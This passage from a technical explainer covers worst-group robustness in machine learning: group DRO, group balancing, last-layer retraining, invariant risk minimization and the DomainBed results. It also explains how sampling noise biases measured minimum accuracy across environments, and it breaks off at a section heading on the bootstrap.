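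When DRO uses cross-entropy as a substitute for accuracy, it can focus training on the wrong hospital. Suppose a model that chooses between two labels is right 80 per cent of the time at one hospital, where it always states 80 per cent confidence, and right 90 per cent of the time at another, where it always states 99.9 per cent confidence. Its average cross-entropy is 0.50 at the first hospital and 0.69 at the second, because its few errors at the second are made with such high confidence. DRO therefore concentrates on the second hospital, although the model is more accurate there. If training lowers the confidence at that hospital to 90 per cent without changing any diagnoses, the loss there falls to 0.33 and the highest loss across the two hospitals falls from 0.69 to 0.50, but worst-case accuracy remains 80 per cent.

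A low enough loss does guarantee accuracy. With two labels, a model that answers wrongly has given the correct label a probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy on that case is at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The highest error rate across environments is therefore at most the highest average cross-entropy divided by 0.69. A highest loss of 0.07 guarantees a worst-case accuracy of about 90 per cent, but the example's 0.50 guarantees only 28 per cent, which is too weak to be useful.

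Hu and colleagues found that the substitution could make DRO without groups completely ineffective. They proved that, for models with a single numerical output, its solution is also a stationary point of ERM with a "steeper" loss, which reacts more strongly to badly misclassified cases. Such a loss makes the model more sensitive to outliers, such as mislabelled examples. In their experiments, DRO without groups had the lowest worst-case loss over the divergence ball under the smooth loss used in training, but its average error rate was higher than ERM's in all twelve comparisons. By their theorem relating average and worst-case error, its worst-case error rate over the ball, which the method was meant to control, could therefore be no lower than ERM's.

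That theorem does not apply to group DRO, because group DRO's uncertainty set has structure, but group DRO still trains on a smooth loss and a finite sample. Large neural networks add another difficulty because they can fit nearly every training example in every group. Sagawa and colleagues observe that a model with almost no training loss is close to optimal for both average and worst-group training loss, so the DRO objective does little to distinguish it from a model trained by ERM.

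## Does training for the worst case raise worst-case accuracy?

Training for the worst case can raise worst-group accuracy by tens of percentage points when a developer knows the groups in advance and has examples of each, although balancing the groups often does about as well. In environments absent from the training data, neither robust training nor its proposed replacements have reliably beaten ordinary empirical risk minimization (ERM).

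### How group DRO works

Group DRO looks for the model with the lowest worst-group training loss. Sagawa and colleagues designed an algorithm that gives each group $g$ a weight $q_g$ and updates the weights and the model together. Each step has three parts:

1. Draw a training example from one of the groups, compute the model's loss $\ell$ on it, and multiply that group's weight by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, where $\eta_q$ is a small positive number.
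2. Divide all the weights by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.
3. Move the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that lowers the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell$.

Suppose the groups are the five hospitals, the loss is 1.2 at hospital 5 and 0.2 at the others, and $\eta_q$ is 0.1. Each round updates every hospital's weight once and raises hospital 5's by about 11 per cent relative to the others. If the losses didn't change, hospital 5's share of the total weight would rise from 20 per cent to 40 per cent after ten rounds and 83 per cent after thirty. In practice, the loss at hospital 5 falls as the model learns from its scans, and the weight shifts to whichever hospital then has the highest loss.

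Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the group with the highest loss at every step, was unstable in some settings. Their gradual version takes less than 5 per cent longer than ordinary training. For convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global minimum, they proved that the model's excess worst-group loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. Neural network losses aren't convex, so the proof doesn't cover them.

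### Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method in 2019 on three datasets that each contain a known spurious correlation. They built the first, Waterbirds, by pasting photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water. Most of its 4,795 training images show landbirds on land (3,498) or waterbirds on water (1,057). Only 184 show landbirds on water, and 56 show waterbirds on land.

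CelebA contains 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell blond hair from dark. Few of the blond people are men (1,387 images), so a model can use signs of gender as a shortcut. MultiNLI has 206,175 training pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The crowdworkers who wrote the contradictions often used words such as "never" and "nobody". Only 1,521 of the implication pairs contain such a word.

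The researchers took networks already trained on other images or text and trained them further on each dataset, either until they fitted the training data almost perfectly or for a small, fixed number of passes (early stopping). Early stopping is a form of regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
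|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, full training: average | 97.3 | 94.8 | 82.5 |
| ERM, full training: worst group | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO, full training: worst group | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| ERM, early stopping: worst group | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO, early stopping: worst group | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |
| Group DRO, early stopping: average | 93.2 | 91.8 | 81.4 |

After full training, group DRO did no better than ERM on CelebA and hardly better on MultiNLI. Both methods had at least 99 per cent accuracy on every group of training examples, so almost no loss remained for group DRO to reweight. The low test scores came from poor generalisation. A network can memorise 56 training images of waterbirds on land without learning anything that helps it classify new ones.

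Regularization prevents this memorizing, so the model must make some errors on the training data, and the objective determines which groups they fall on. Sagawa and colleagues showed this with a second technique, a penalty on large parameter values, which they made 1,000 times stronger than usual for CelebA and 10,000 times stronger for Waterbirds. With the stronger penalty on Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 35.7 per cent on the training data and 21.3 per cent on the test data. Group DRO's was 97.5 per cent on the training data and 84.6 per cent on the test data. On MultiNLI, only early stopping helped, and a stronger penalty didn't.

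Waterbirds is an exception to this account, because group DRO beat ERM there by 17 points even after both methods had trained until they classified every training image correctly. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly in this regime and don't explain the gap. It may arise because many different networks fit the training data perfectly, and the group weights affect which one training reaches.

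Group DRO's advantage is inflated in the early-stopping rows because stopping early made ERM much worse on two of the datasets. When the researchers tuned each method separately, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 63.7 per cent on Waterbirds, 47.8 on CelebA and 66.4 on MultiNLI, against 91.4, 88.9 and 77.7 for group DRO. Group DRO was still better by 28, 41 and 11 points, though its average accuracy was between 1.4 and 3.5 points lower than ERM's.

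Part of the Waterbirds gain came from an adjustment for group size. Accuracy falls more between training and test data for small groups, so Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group and $C$ is a constant. With $C = 2$, the best value on validation data, this adds 0.27 to the loss for waterbirds on land and only 0.03 for landbirds on land. Combined with the strong penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent and lowered average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7 per cent.

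### Balancing the groups instead

Sagawa and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which fixes the weights in advance so that every group counts equally. It achieved most of group DRO's gain on Waterbirds and CelebA, with worst-group accuracy of 88.0 and 83.3 per cent respectively. On MultiNLI it reached only 64.8 per cent, slightly below ERM.

Sagawa and colleagues proved that when the loss is convex, the group DRO solution is among the best models for some fixed set of weights, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the group DRO problem. When the loss is not convex, such weights may not exist. The researchers constructed an example with two data points in which the group DRO solution has a worst loss of 0.6, while every choice of weights gives a worst loss of 1.0.

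In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared these methods more thoroughly. They added a dataset of toxic comments, tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method on each dataset, and ran every combination five times. They balanced groups either by reweighting, which draws examples from each group equally often, or by subsampling, which randomly discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

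| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | Toxic comments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Reweighting | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Subsampling | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

The three methods that use group labels didn't differ significantly except on MultiNLI, where group DRO was more than 8 points ahead. Idrissi and colleagues suggest this is because the MultiNLI shortcut, the presence of negation words, helps with only a small proportion of examples. These words appear in about 7 per cent of the training pairs.

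Subsampling does well even though it keeps only 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images and 5,548 of the 162,770 CelebA images. In the reduced Waterbirds set, half of the birds of each kind appear on water, so the background no longer predicts the label. A reweighted network still trains on all the majority images and can eventually memorise the rare ones. In Idrissi and colleagues' artificial example, reweighting worked only if they stopped training at the right time.

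*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives a theoretical reason why discarding data can help a support vector machine, a linear classifier that sets its boundary by the training examples closest to it. The proof applies to data with heavy tails, where extreme values are fairly common. A larger group will usually contain more extreme examples, which can push the boundary towards the smaller group. Cutting all groups to the same size removes that imbalance.

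The ERM row also shows higher accuracy on Waterbirds than the 2019 results, at 85.5 per cent instead of 63.7. Idrissi and colleagues used the same type of network as Sagawa and colleagues, but apparently got a better result because they tuned ERM more widely. Group DRO's lead over ERM shrank from 28 points to less than 2 on Waterbirds and from 41 to about 7 on CelebA, but hardly changed on MultiNLI.

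Tuning could do this because the researchers chose the settings and the stopping time by worst-group accuracy on a validation set (labelled examples kept out of training). When they chose by average validation accuracy instead, mean worst-group accuracy over the four datasets fell by 15.6 points for ERM and 14.9 for group DRO. Switching from ERM to group DRO raised it by only 7 points, so using worst-group accuracy to tune the models helped more than training for it.

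### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of a neural network turns the features computed by earlier layers into a score for each label. The method in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) keeps the features of an ERM model and fits only a new last layer, on a small dataset with balanced groups. If this works, the network had already learned features that distinguish the birds, and its old last layer merely gave too much weight to the background. The method takes little compute because the last layer has few parameters, but it can't add a feature that the network never learned.

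*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) compares last-layer retraining with other methods, all without access to group labels except one, which is marked as an exception. Last-layer retraining reached 89.0 per cent on the worst Waterbirds group, against 69.1 for ERM. On MultiNLI it scored 63.8, below ERM's 66.4. Whether retraining is "sufficient", as the title of the original paper on the method claims, therefore depends on the dataset and on the data available for retraining.

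### Methods that need no group labels

Just Train Twice, an early method for data without group labels, trains a model briefly, finds the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second model on a dataset that repeats those examples many times. The method assumes that a briefly trained model uses the shortcut, so most of the model's errors are on examples where the shortcut fails.

Just Train Twice uses no group labels in training, but the developer must choose how long to train the first model and how many times to repeat the examples it misclassifies. Researchers usually make these choices using a validation set that has group labels. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* lists a worst-group accuracy of 81.1 per cent on CelebA with such labels, a figure taken from earlier work. In the paper's own test without them, Just Train Twice scored 48.3 per cent,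 lower than ERM's 57.6.

The same researchers developed MARLA, a method that starts with an ordinary ERM model and held-out data. It gives each held-out example a weight proportional to $e^{\gamma(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the correct label and $\gamma$ is a positive constant, so examples with a lower $p$ count for more. It then finds the few directions in feature space along which the weighted examples vary most, and learns a correction to the model's scores using only those directions. If group labels aren't available, the developer chooses the settings that maximize the lowest accuracy on any one label, such as "waterbird".

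These are the worst-group accuracies, in per cent, when no group labels were available for training or tuning.

| | ERM | Just Train Twice | Last-layer retraining | MARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 71.2 | 89.0 | 90.1 |
| CelebA | 57.6 | 48.3 | 73.7 | 82.8 |
| Toxic comments | 63.2 | 51.0 | 64.4 | 71.6 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 65.1 | 63.8 | 69.7 |
| Chest X-rays | 41.7 | 60.4 | 75.8 | 75.3 |

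MARLA improved on ERM in every comparison, including by 0.9 and 6.1 points on two sets of patient records. On the chest X-rays, it raised accuracy in the worst group by 34 points but lowered average accuracy from 88.6 to 79.6 per cent, so a hospital would have to decide whether the gain justified the loss.

The comparison is less convincing when group labels are available for tuning. MARLA then scores 90.7 per cent on Waterbirds, while the same table lists ERM at 69.1, the same as without the labels. Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.5 by tuning ERM with group labels. MARLA's lead over that result would be about 5 points rather than 22, although the two papers' experiments differ in other ways.

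Developers may also know only some of the relevant groups. For this case, the MARLA researchers proved that any population divided into groups has at least one group such that, if it is omitted, either ERM is as good as group DRO on the remaining groups or some group DRO solution does worse than ERM on the omitted group. They acknowledge that this doesn't mean every omission does harm.

In their experiments, group DRO helped even with incomplete labels. With labels for only one identity on the toxic comments, its worst accuracy over all the identity groups was between 62.9 and 66.7 per cent, depending on which identity was labelled, while ERM's was 48.0. On chest X-rays with only race or only gender labelled, its accuracy on the worst combination of the two was about 70 per cent, against 41.7 for ERM. MARLA beat group DRO in four of these five tests, but by less than 4 points each time, and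 group DRO's X-ray results varied by more than 7 points between runs.

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) describes a way to find the rare examples after a model has finished training. Kumar blurred every Waterbirds training image and recorded whether the model changed its answer. The answer changed for about 70 per cent of the images in the two rare groups, compared with 7.3 per cent of landbirds on land and 3.5 per cent of waterbirds on water. He argues that the model classifies the common images by one shared rule but has memorised the rare ones individually, which makes its answers on them fragile.

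Kumar then trained a new model, sampling equally from the images that had changed and those that hadn't within each type of bird. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3 to 80.8 per cent, compared with 85.8 per cent when he used true group labels. It improved even though 293 of the 462 images that changed belonged to the common groups. He tested only one dataset, with one random seed and one strength of blur. Blurring also suits Waterbirds unusually well, because it removes the bird's fine detail but leaves the background colours. If the shortcut were a small mark left by a scanner, blurring would remove it, and the test might pick out the wrong images.

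### Training for environments the model has never met

In all of these experiments, the worst group was already in the training data. A model can still fail in a new environment. In Arjovsky's linear example, which has a stable input $X_1$ and a spurious input $X_2$, the strength of the spurious link, $\beta$, was 10 and 20 in training but could be $-200$ elsewhere.

The table gives the best linear rule under each training method and that rule's mean squared error. Arjovsky derives the coefficients in the first row, and the next two rows follow from his definitions.

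| Training | Weight on $X_1$ | Weight on $X_2$ | Highest training error | Error at $\beta = -200$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, $\beta = 10$ only | 0.010 | 0.099 | 0.01 | 865 |
| ERM, both environments | 0.185 | 0.054 | 0.29 | 277 |
| Group DRO, both environments | 0.204 | 0.060 | 0.20 | 332 |
| $X_1$ alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Group DRO lowers the highest error across the training environments from 0.29 to 0.20. But it does worse than ERM in the new environment because it puts slightly more weight on the spurious input, $X_2$. As Arjovsky's theorem implies, reweighting the two training environments doesn't lead the model to drop $X_2$.

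### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky's remedy uses the differences between the training environments as evidence. The best coefficient for predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ alone is 1 in both environments, while the best coefficient for predicting it from $X_2$ alone is about 0.100 when $\beta$ is 10 and 0.050 when $\beta$ is 20. A developer who accepts only inputs whose best coefficient stays the same would keep $X_1$ and discard $X_2$.

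Images need a more general version, because no single pixel has a stable relation to the label. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for a function $\Phi$ that turns an input into features and a classifier $w$ that turns the features into a prediction. It solves

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every training environment } e.$$

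The condition means that changing only the classifier cannot improve the predictions in any one environment. This is very hard to enforce exactly, so the practical version adds a penalty for each environment, $\lambda \lVert \nabla_w R^e(w \circ \Phi) \rVert^2$. The gradient in the penalty is zero when the classifier is the best one for that environment, if fitting the classifier is a convex problem.

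Arjovsky proved that a model with low training error will also have low error in a new environment if the relation between its features and the label is nearly the same in all possible environments. But a developer can check this stability only in the training environments. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied how reliable this check is. In their setting, some features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while the relation for others, called environmental features, changes. They assumed unlimited data from each training environment, so any failure would come from the training objective itself.

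When the model is linear and the inputs are linear combinations of these features, IRM succeeds if there are more training environments than dimensions of environmental features. With an equal number or fewer, its solution relies on environmental features. Arjovsky's example is an easy case because it has two environments and only one spurious input. Photographs from five hospitals might differ in hundreds of ways, so five environments would be far too few.

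For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that a predictor can nearly satisfy the IRM objective and look almost the same as the ideal one on the training data, yet act like an ERM model in environments sufficiently far from the training ones. Its accuracy is close to zero if the environmental features reverse their relation to the label. The theorem shows that the objective allows such a predictor, but not that training would find it. They extended their results to several related methods, including Krueger and colleagues' penalty on the variance of risks.

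*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* reports that the practical version of IRM can fail even on very simple problems close to those that motivated the method, and can do worse than ERM in new environments. It is also very sensitive to which examples are in the training sample. Its results on known groups are uneven. In the 2026 comparison with incomplete labels, IRM reached about 71 per cent on the worst group of chest X-rays, against 41.7 for ERM. On records of heart patients, IRM scored 44.8 and ERM 91.1 when the researchers tuned the models using only age groups.

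### DomainBed and the strength of ordinary training

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested whether specialised methods help in new environments when every method gets the same treatment. Its software, DomainBed, covered seven image datasets and nine training methods. For each dataset, the researchers held out one environment at a time, trained on the rest, and tried 20 random settings per method. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

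Average accuracy over the seven collections was 67.0 per cent for ERM, 66.0 for IRM and 65.5 for group DRO. The best method, which matches the statistics of features between environments, reached 67.2. IRM and group DRO trailed ERM mostly because of one large collection, DomainNet. Without it, ERM, IRM and group DRO would all average between 70.9 and 71.3 per cent. ERM also beat the best previously published results on four of the collections. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this mainly to a larger network, more varied alterations of the training images and careful tuning.

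The way researchers chose settings mattered more than the training method. In their main comparison, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings by accuracy on held-back data from the training environments. On Colored MNIST, where the digits' colour misleads the model in one environment, IRM then scored 51.8 per cent and ERM 52.0. When they used data from the test environment instead, IRM reached 70.2, group DRO 61.2 and ERM 58.5. IRM could therefore find a better model, but choosing settings by accuracy in the training environments did not select it.

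Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow that better methods may be possible. They point out that each method assumes a different kind of stability between environments, and that nobody can test this assumption in advance. They also note that some of their tests, such as recognising cartoons after training on other kinds of pictures, are unlike most practical problems.

Their main results are averages over held-out environments, and methods can rank differently by minimum accuracy. For four collections, they list the accuracy of ERM and of the best earlier method in each environment. The table shows the average and lowest of these accuracies, in per cent.

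| | Average: earlier method | Average: ERM | Lowest: earlier method | Lowest: ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 97.2 | 98.0 | 93.0 | 95.6 |
| PACS | 84.5 | 85.7 | 78.6 | 78.0 |
| VLCS | 75.9 | 77.4 | 67.6 | 63.3 |
| Office-Home | 65.5 | 67.5 | 52.3 | 53.4 |

ERM has a higher average accuracy on all four datasets but a lower minimum on PACS and VLCS. The difference on PACS is small, and the earlier methods used different networks and tuning, so the table can't show that those methods are more robust. It does show that ERM's higher average accuracy doesn't imply higher worst-case accuracy.

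## How much of a low minimum is sampling noise?

A model's measured accuracy at a hospital depends partly on which scans happened to be in the test. Averaging over hospitals cancels some of this error. The lowest measured accuracy, however, tends to fall below the lowest true accuracy, because taking the minimum favors hospitals where the model scored worse than usual by chance. When there are many environments with few examples each, the error can reach several percentage points, enough to reverse a comparison between two similar models.

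Measured accuracy is less noisy when the test has more examples. If a model's true accuracy is $a$ and the test has $n$ independent examples, the measured accuracy has a standard error (its typical distance from $a$) of $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. At a true accuracy of 90 per cent, the standard error is 3 percentage points with 100 examples and 0.95 points with 1,000.

### Why the minimum comes out too low

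Suppose a model's true accuracy is lowest at hospital 5. Over many repeated tests, its measured accuracy there would be right on average. The reported minimum can't be higher than the figure for hospital 5, and it is lower whenever another hospital happens to score worse. On average, therefore,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_e \hat{a}_e\Big] \;\leq\; \min_e a_e,$$

where $\hat{a}_e$ is the measured accuracy in environment $e$ and $a_e$ is the true one. The bias is negligible if one environment is far worse than the others, because that environment will have the lowest score in almost every test. It is greatest when all the environments are equally hard, because then any of them can end up lowest by chance.

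Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 90 per cent in each of ten environments. The lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so with 100 test examples per environment, the expected minimum is about 85.4 per cent. (An exact calculation gives 85.2, because the distribution of scores is skewed towards low values.) With 1,000 examples per environment, it is about 88.5 per cent. A tester who saw 85 per cent in one environment with 100 examples might therefore spend weeks looking for a weakness that doesn't exist.

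The same arithmetic changes the comparison between models A and B. Suppose each of the five hospitals supplied 200 scans. B scored between 84 and 89 per cent, with a mean of 87. If its true accuracy were 87 per cent everywhere, the lowest of its five scores would be about 84 on average, which matches the tester's result. B's results therefore give no reason to think that any hospital is harder for it than the others. If A's true accuracy were 90 per cent everywhere, equal to its mean score, its lowest score would be about 87.5 on average, so noise can't explain its actual low of 68. Noise lowers the minimum more for a model that performs evenly than for one with a single clear failure, so B's advantage in worst-case accuracy is probably larger than these scores suggest.

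When two models take the same test, a tester can reduce the noise by comparing their answers question by question, because both face the same easy and hard cases. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two language models each solve about half of the problems, the difference between their scores must be at least 11 points to be statistically significant when the tester treats the scores as unrelated, and 8 points when the answers are paired. Language models also give different answers to the same question on different attempts. Pairing the answers and averaging over repeated attempts reduces the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

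Neither pairing nor repeated attempts fully solves the problem of sampling noise in minima. If model A does worst at hospital 5 and model B at hospital 2, their minima come from different scans, so the tester can't pair them. Repeated attempts remove only the noise in the model's answers. A tester who asks the same 20 questions a hundred times will measure the model's accuracy on those 20 very precisely but learn little about its accuracy on others.

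### Dividing the data more finely

A tester with a fixed amount of data can choose how many groups to divide it into. The table shows how the expected minimum accuracy changes with the number of groups when 10,000 examples are split evenly and the true accuracy is 90 per cent in every group. The values use the normal approximation.

| Groups | Examples in each | Expected lowest accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
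| 5 | 2,000 | 89.2 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 88.5 |
| 50 | 200 | 85.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 82.5 |

Having more groups makes it more likely that at least one will score low by chance, and having fewer examples in each group makes every score noisier. The second effect is stronger here. Going from 5 groups to 100 roughly doubles the expected number of standard errors between the lowest score and the mean, but it makes the standard error more than four times as large.

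Dividing the data into smaller groups can also lower the minimum by revealing real differences in accuracy. Suppose a hospital has two scanners, and a model is right on 94 per cent of 800 scans from one and 74 per cent of 200 scans from the other. Its accuracy for the whole hospital is 90 per cent, which hides the problem with the second scanner. Splitting a group cannot raise the minimum, because the group's accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies of its parts.

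A tester can distinguish sampling noise from a real fault by splitting the test data in half, using one half to find the worst group and the other to measure its accuracy. If every group has a true accuracy of 90 per cent, the chosen group will average 90 per cent on the second half. If the faulty scanner caused the low score, the score will stay near 74 per cent. This method leaves fewer examples for each step, and the tester may pick the wrong group from the first half, in which case the result from the second half will overstate the worst group's accuracy.

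Demographic groups can be very small. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) examines how to compare error rates between groups when group membership is recorded imprecisely. Non-Hispanic white people made up about 55 per cent of its case study sample, while the smallest groups, such as American Indians and Alaska Natives, often made up less than 1 per cent. In a sample of 2,000, that would be fewer than 20 people, and an accuracy near 90 per cent would have a standard error of about 7 points. The paper found that larger samples reduced sampling error but not the bias from imprecise records. It concludes that sampling error is probably the bigger problem for very small groups.

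### From four groups to 144

Waterbirds has only four groups, so it can't show how worst-group accuracy behaves when there are many. Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) built *Stylized Meta-Album*, a benchmark with 4,800 groups. They took 12 image collections, including birds, aircraft and textures, with 20 classes each, and used a neural network to redraw the pictures in 20 styles, such as "Chinese art" and "autumn leaves". Each combination of class and style is a group, so each collection has 400.

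To study spurious correlations, they chose $K$ classes and $K$ styles from a collection, which gives $K^2$ groups. In the training data, each class appeared mainly in one style, and they kept only 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the images in its other styles. They balanced the groups in the validation and test data. They ran the seven training methods from Idrissi and colleagues' comparison on eight collections, with $K$ between 2 and 12, giving 4 to 144 groups.

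Mussard and colleagues explain the effect of more groups with a simple model. If the groups' accuracies are independent draws with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, they put the expected minimum at

$$\mu - \sigma\sqrt{2\log K^2}.$$

The formula is an approximation for a very large number of normally distributed accuracies, and it exaggerates the drop when there are fewer groups. For ten groups it gives 2.15 standard deviations instead of 1.54, and even for 400 it gives 3.46 instead of about 2.97. The $\sigma$ in the formula also includes real differences between groups, and any drop in the minimum that they cause is not sampling noise.

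On the textures and aircraft, worst-group accuracy fell to zero or nearly zero as $K$ grew, although average accuracy stayed fairly high. Noise alone can't explain this, because a texture group has about 36 test images, and a model with a true accuracy of 50 per cent would have less than one chance in a billion of getting them all wrong. Some groups must have been very hard. The task also became harder as $K$ grew, because a model had to choose between 12 classes instead of 2. The results therefore don't show how much of the fall came from the number of groups.

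The ranking of methods changed too. With two classes, two styles and the strongest spurious correlation, subsampling the groups to equal size gave the best worst-group accuracy on six of the eight collections. Group DRO was best on the other two, dogs and diseased plants, but subsampling did better than it on both with eight classes and eight styles. At $K = 12$, none of the methods that train without group labels did significantly better than ERM on any collection.

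Mussard and colleagues suggest that ERM catches up because a model that sees each class in many styles relies less on any one style. That may be true, but they also acknowledge that methods become hard to tell apart when all their worst-group scores are very low. The lack of a significant difference on the hardest collections may therefore be due more to the limits of the measure than to similarity between the methods.

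They recommend choosing a model's settings by "top-M worst-group accuracy" instead, which is the average accuracy of the $M$ lowest-scoring groups. Averaging makes the score less dependent on one unlucky result. In the example with ten equal environments of 100 examples each, the lowest three would average about 86.8 per cent, compared with 85.4 for the minimum. This is still below the true 90, but the bias is about a third smaller.

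To test the idea, they tuned the subsampling method by average accuracy, by worst-group accuracy, or by average accuracy on the three worst groups. They then compared the resulting models' worst-group accuracy on test data. These are the results in per cent for $K = 8$, which gives 64 groups.

| | Tuned by average | Tuned by worst group | Tuned by worst three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 19.8 | 21.5 | 22.7 |
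| Birds | 85.3 | 84.2 | 94.2 |
| Dogs | 31.2 | 34.9 | 34.3 |
| Plants | 64.3 | 59.5 | 66.9 |
| Aerial scenes | 56.9 | 55.5 | 59.1 |
| Textures | 5.4 | 4.3 | 6.6 |

Tuning by accuracy on the worst three groups beat tuning by accuracy on the worst one on five of the six collections. The gains for birds and plants were several times the standard errors, while the gain for aircraft was well within them. Tuning by average accuracy also beat tuning by worst-group accuracy on four collections, even though the final test measured worst-group accuracy. With 16 groups, tuning by the worst three did better on only three of the six collections.

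Mussard and colleagues attribute the failure to their search procedure, which chooses each new setting based on the scores of earlier ones. If most settings score zero, or the scores vary randomly, the earlier scores don't help it choose.

### Choosing a model with two images per group

Idrissi and colleagues found that choosing settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data helped more than switching to group DRO, but their validation sets were much larger than many hospitals could supply. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) used scarce validation data to compare five ways of correcting a model that relies on a shortcut, including group DRO and last-layer retraining. Four of their five image tasks had 800 training images and 200 validation images. The shortcut worked for 98 per cent of the images in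 the affected classes, which left two validation images in each rare group.

A model's accuracy on two images can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. Before any correction, the models' worst-group accuracy on the hair-colour task was 50 per cent on the validation data, but 38 and 41 per cent on the much larger test sets for the task's two versions. On five of the other datasets, it was 0 per cent on the validation data and between 1 and 12 per cent on the test data.

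For most of the corrections, Delzer and Bender chose settings by the average of the four groups' accuracies instead of the minimum. One image in a two-image group still changes that average by 12.5 points. Suppose a developer tries 20 settings, and each produces a model with a true accuracy of 60 per cent on a rare group with two validation images. Each model has a 36 per cent chance of classifying both images correctly, so about seven of the 20 will score 100 per cent on that group.

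The lowest of several noisy group scores is too low on average. Model selection causes the opposite error, because a developer who picks the best of many models by their noisy validation scores will usually get one whose score is too high. The two errors won't reliably cancel, because the size of the first depends on the number of groups and the size of the second on the number of settings tried.

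Delzer and Bender found that validation scores were consistently higher than test scores and sometimes led to the wrong choice of settings. One method removes the shortcut's signal at a chosen layer of the network. On the version of the hair-colour task in which blond men were rare, validation accuracy was highest when the method was applied at layer 1, but test accuracy was highest at layer 6. On a simple artificial task with coloured squares, validation and test accuracy were both highest at layer 1, so scarce validation data did not always lead to a bad choice.

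Wrong group labels made the problem worse. In a task of detecting smiles, Delzer and Bender also used an algorithm to guess the groups. Only 20 per cent of the images it put in one of the rare groups belonged there. When they used the guessed labels to choose settings for another correction method, the selected model's accuracy on test data averaged 57.0 per cent across the groups, against 68.7 with the true labels. One of the other 19 leading candidates would have come close to 68.7, so the method had produced a good model that selection on the validation data missed.

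On a real medical dataset of ovarian follicles, the chosen settings gave an average group accuracy of 76.6 per cent, while slightly different settings would have reached 81.1. This gap is weaker evidence than it seems because the test set was only about a tenth of the dataset's 1,507 images, so a few images in the smaller groups could account for it.

### Intervals for every environment at once

A 95 per cent confidence interval misses the true accuracy in about one test out of twenty. If a tester computes one for each of ten environments, the chance that at least one misses is about 40 per cent. The interval for the lowest-scoring environment is one of the most likely to miss, because a score is more likely to be the lowest when chance has pushed it below the true accuracy.

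A tester can allow for this with wider intervals. Hoeffding's inequality says that the chance of a measured accuracy being more than $t$ away from the true one is at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$. A Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5 per cent chance of error among the environments, which gives each of ten environments 0.5 per cent. For $k$ environments with $n$ examples each and a total chance of error of $\delta$, the margin is

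$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For ten environments with 1,000 examples each, the margin of error is about 5.5 points, or 5.1 if the tester only wants to guard against overstating the accuracy. If every measured accuracy is within 5.5 points of the truth, the measured minimum is also within 5.5 points of the true minimum. A reported minimum of 88.5 per cent would therefore mean a true minimum between 83 and 94 per cent.

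Adding environments widens the margin only a little, to 6.4 points for a hundred environments of 1,000 examples each. Using fewer examples per environment widens it much more, to 17 points for ten environments of 100 examples each. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it holds for any true accuracy, including 50 per cent, where the noise is greatest. For accuracies near 90 per cent, intervals based on the normal approximation, with the same correction, have a margin of about 2.7 points at 1,000 examples.

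These calculations assume the examples are independent. A thousand scans from 200 patients contain less information than a thousand scans from different people, so the true margin would be wider. The intervals also apply only to the environments in the test, not to hospitals outside it.

### Why the bootstrap struggles with a minimum

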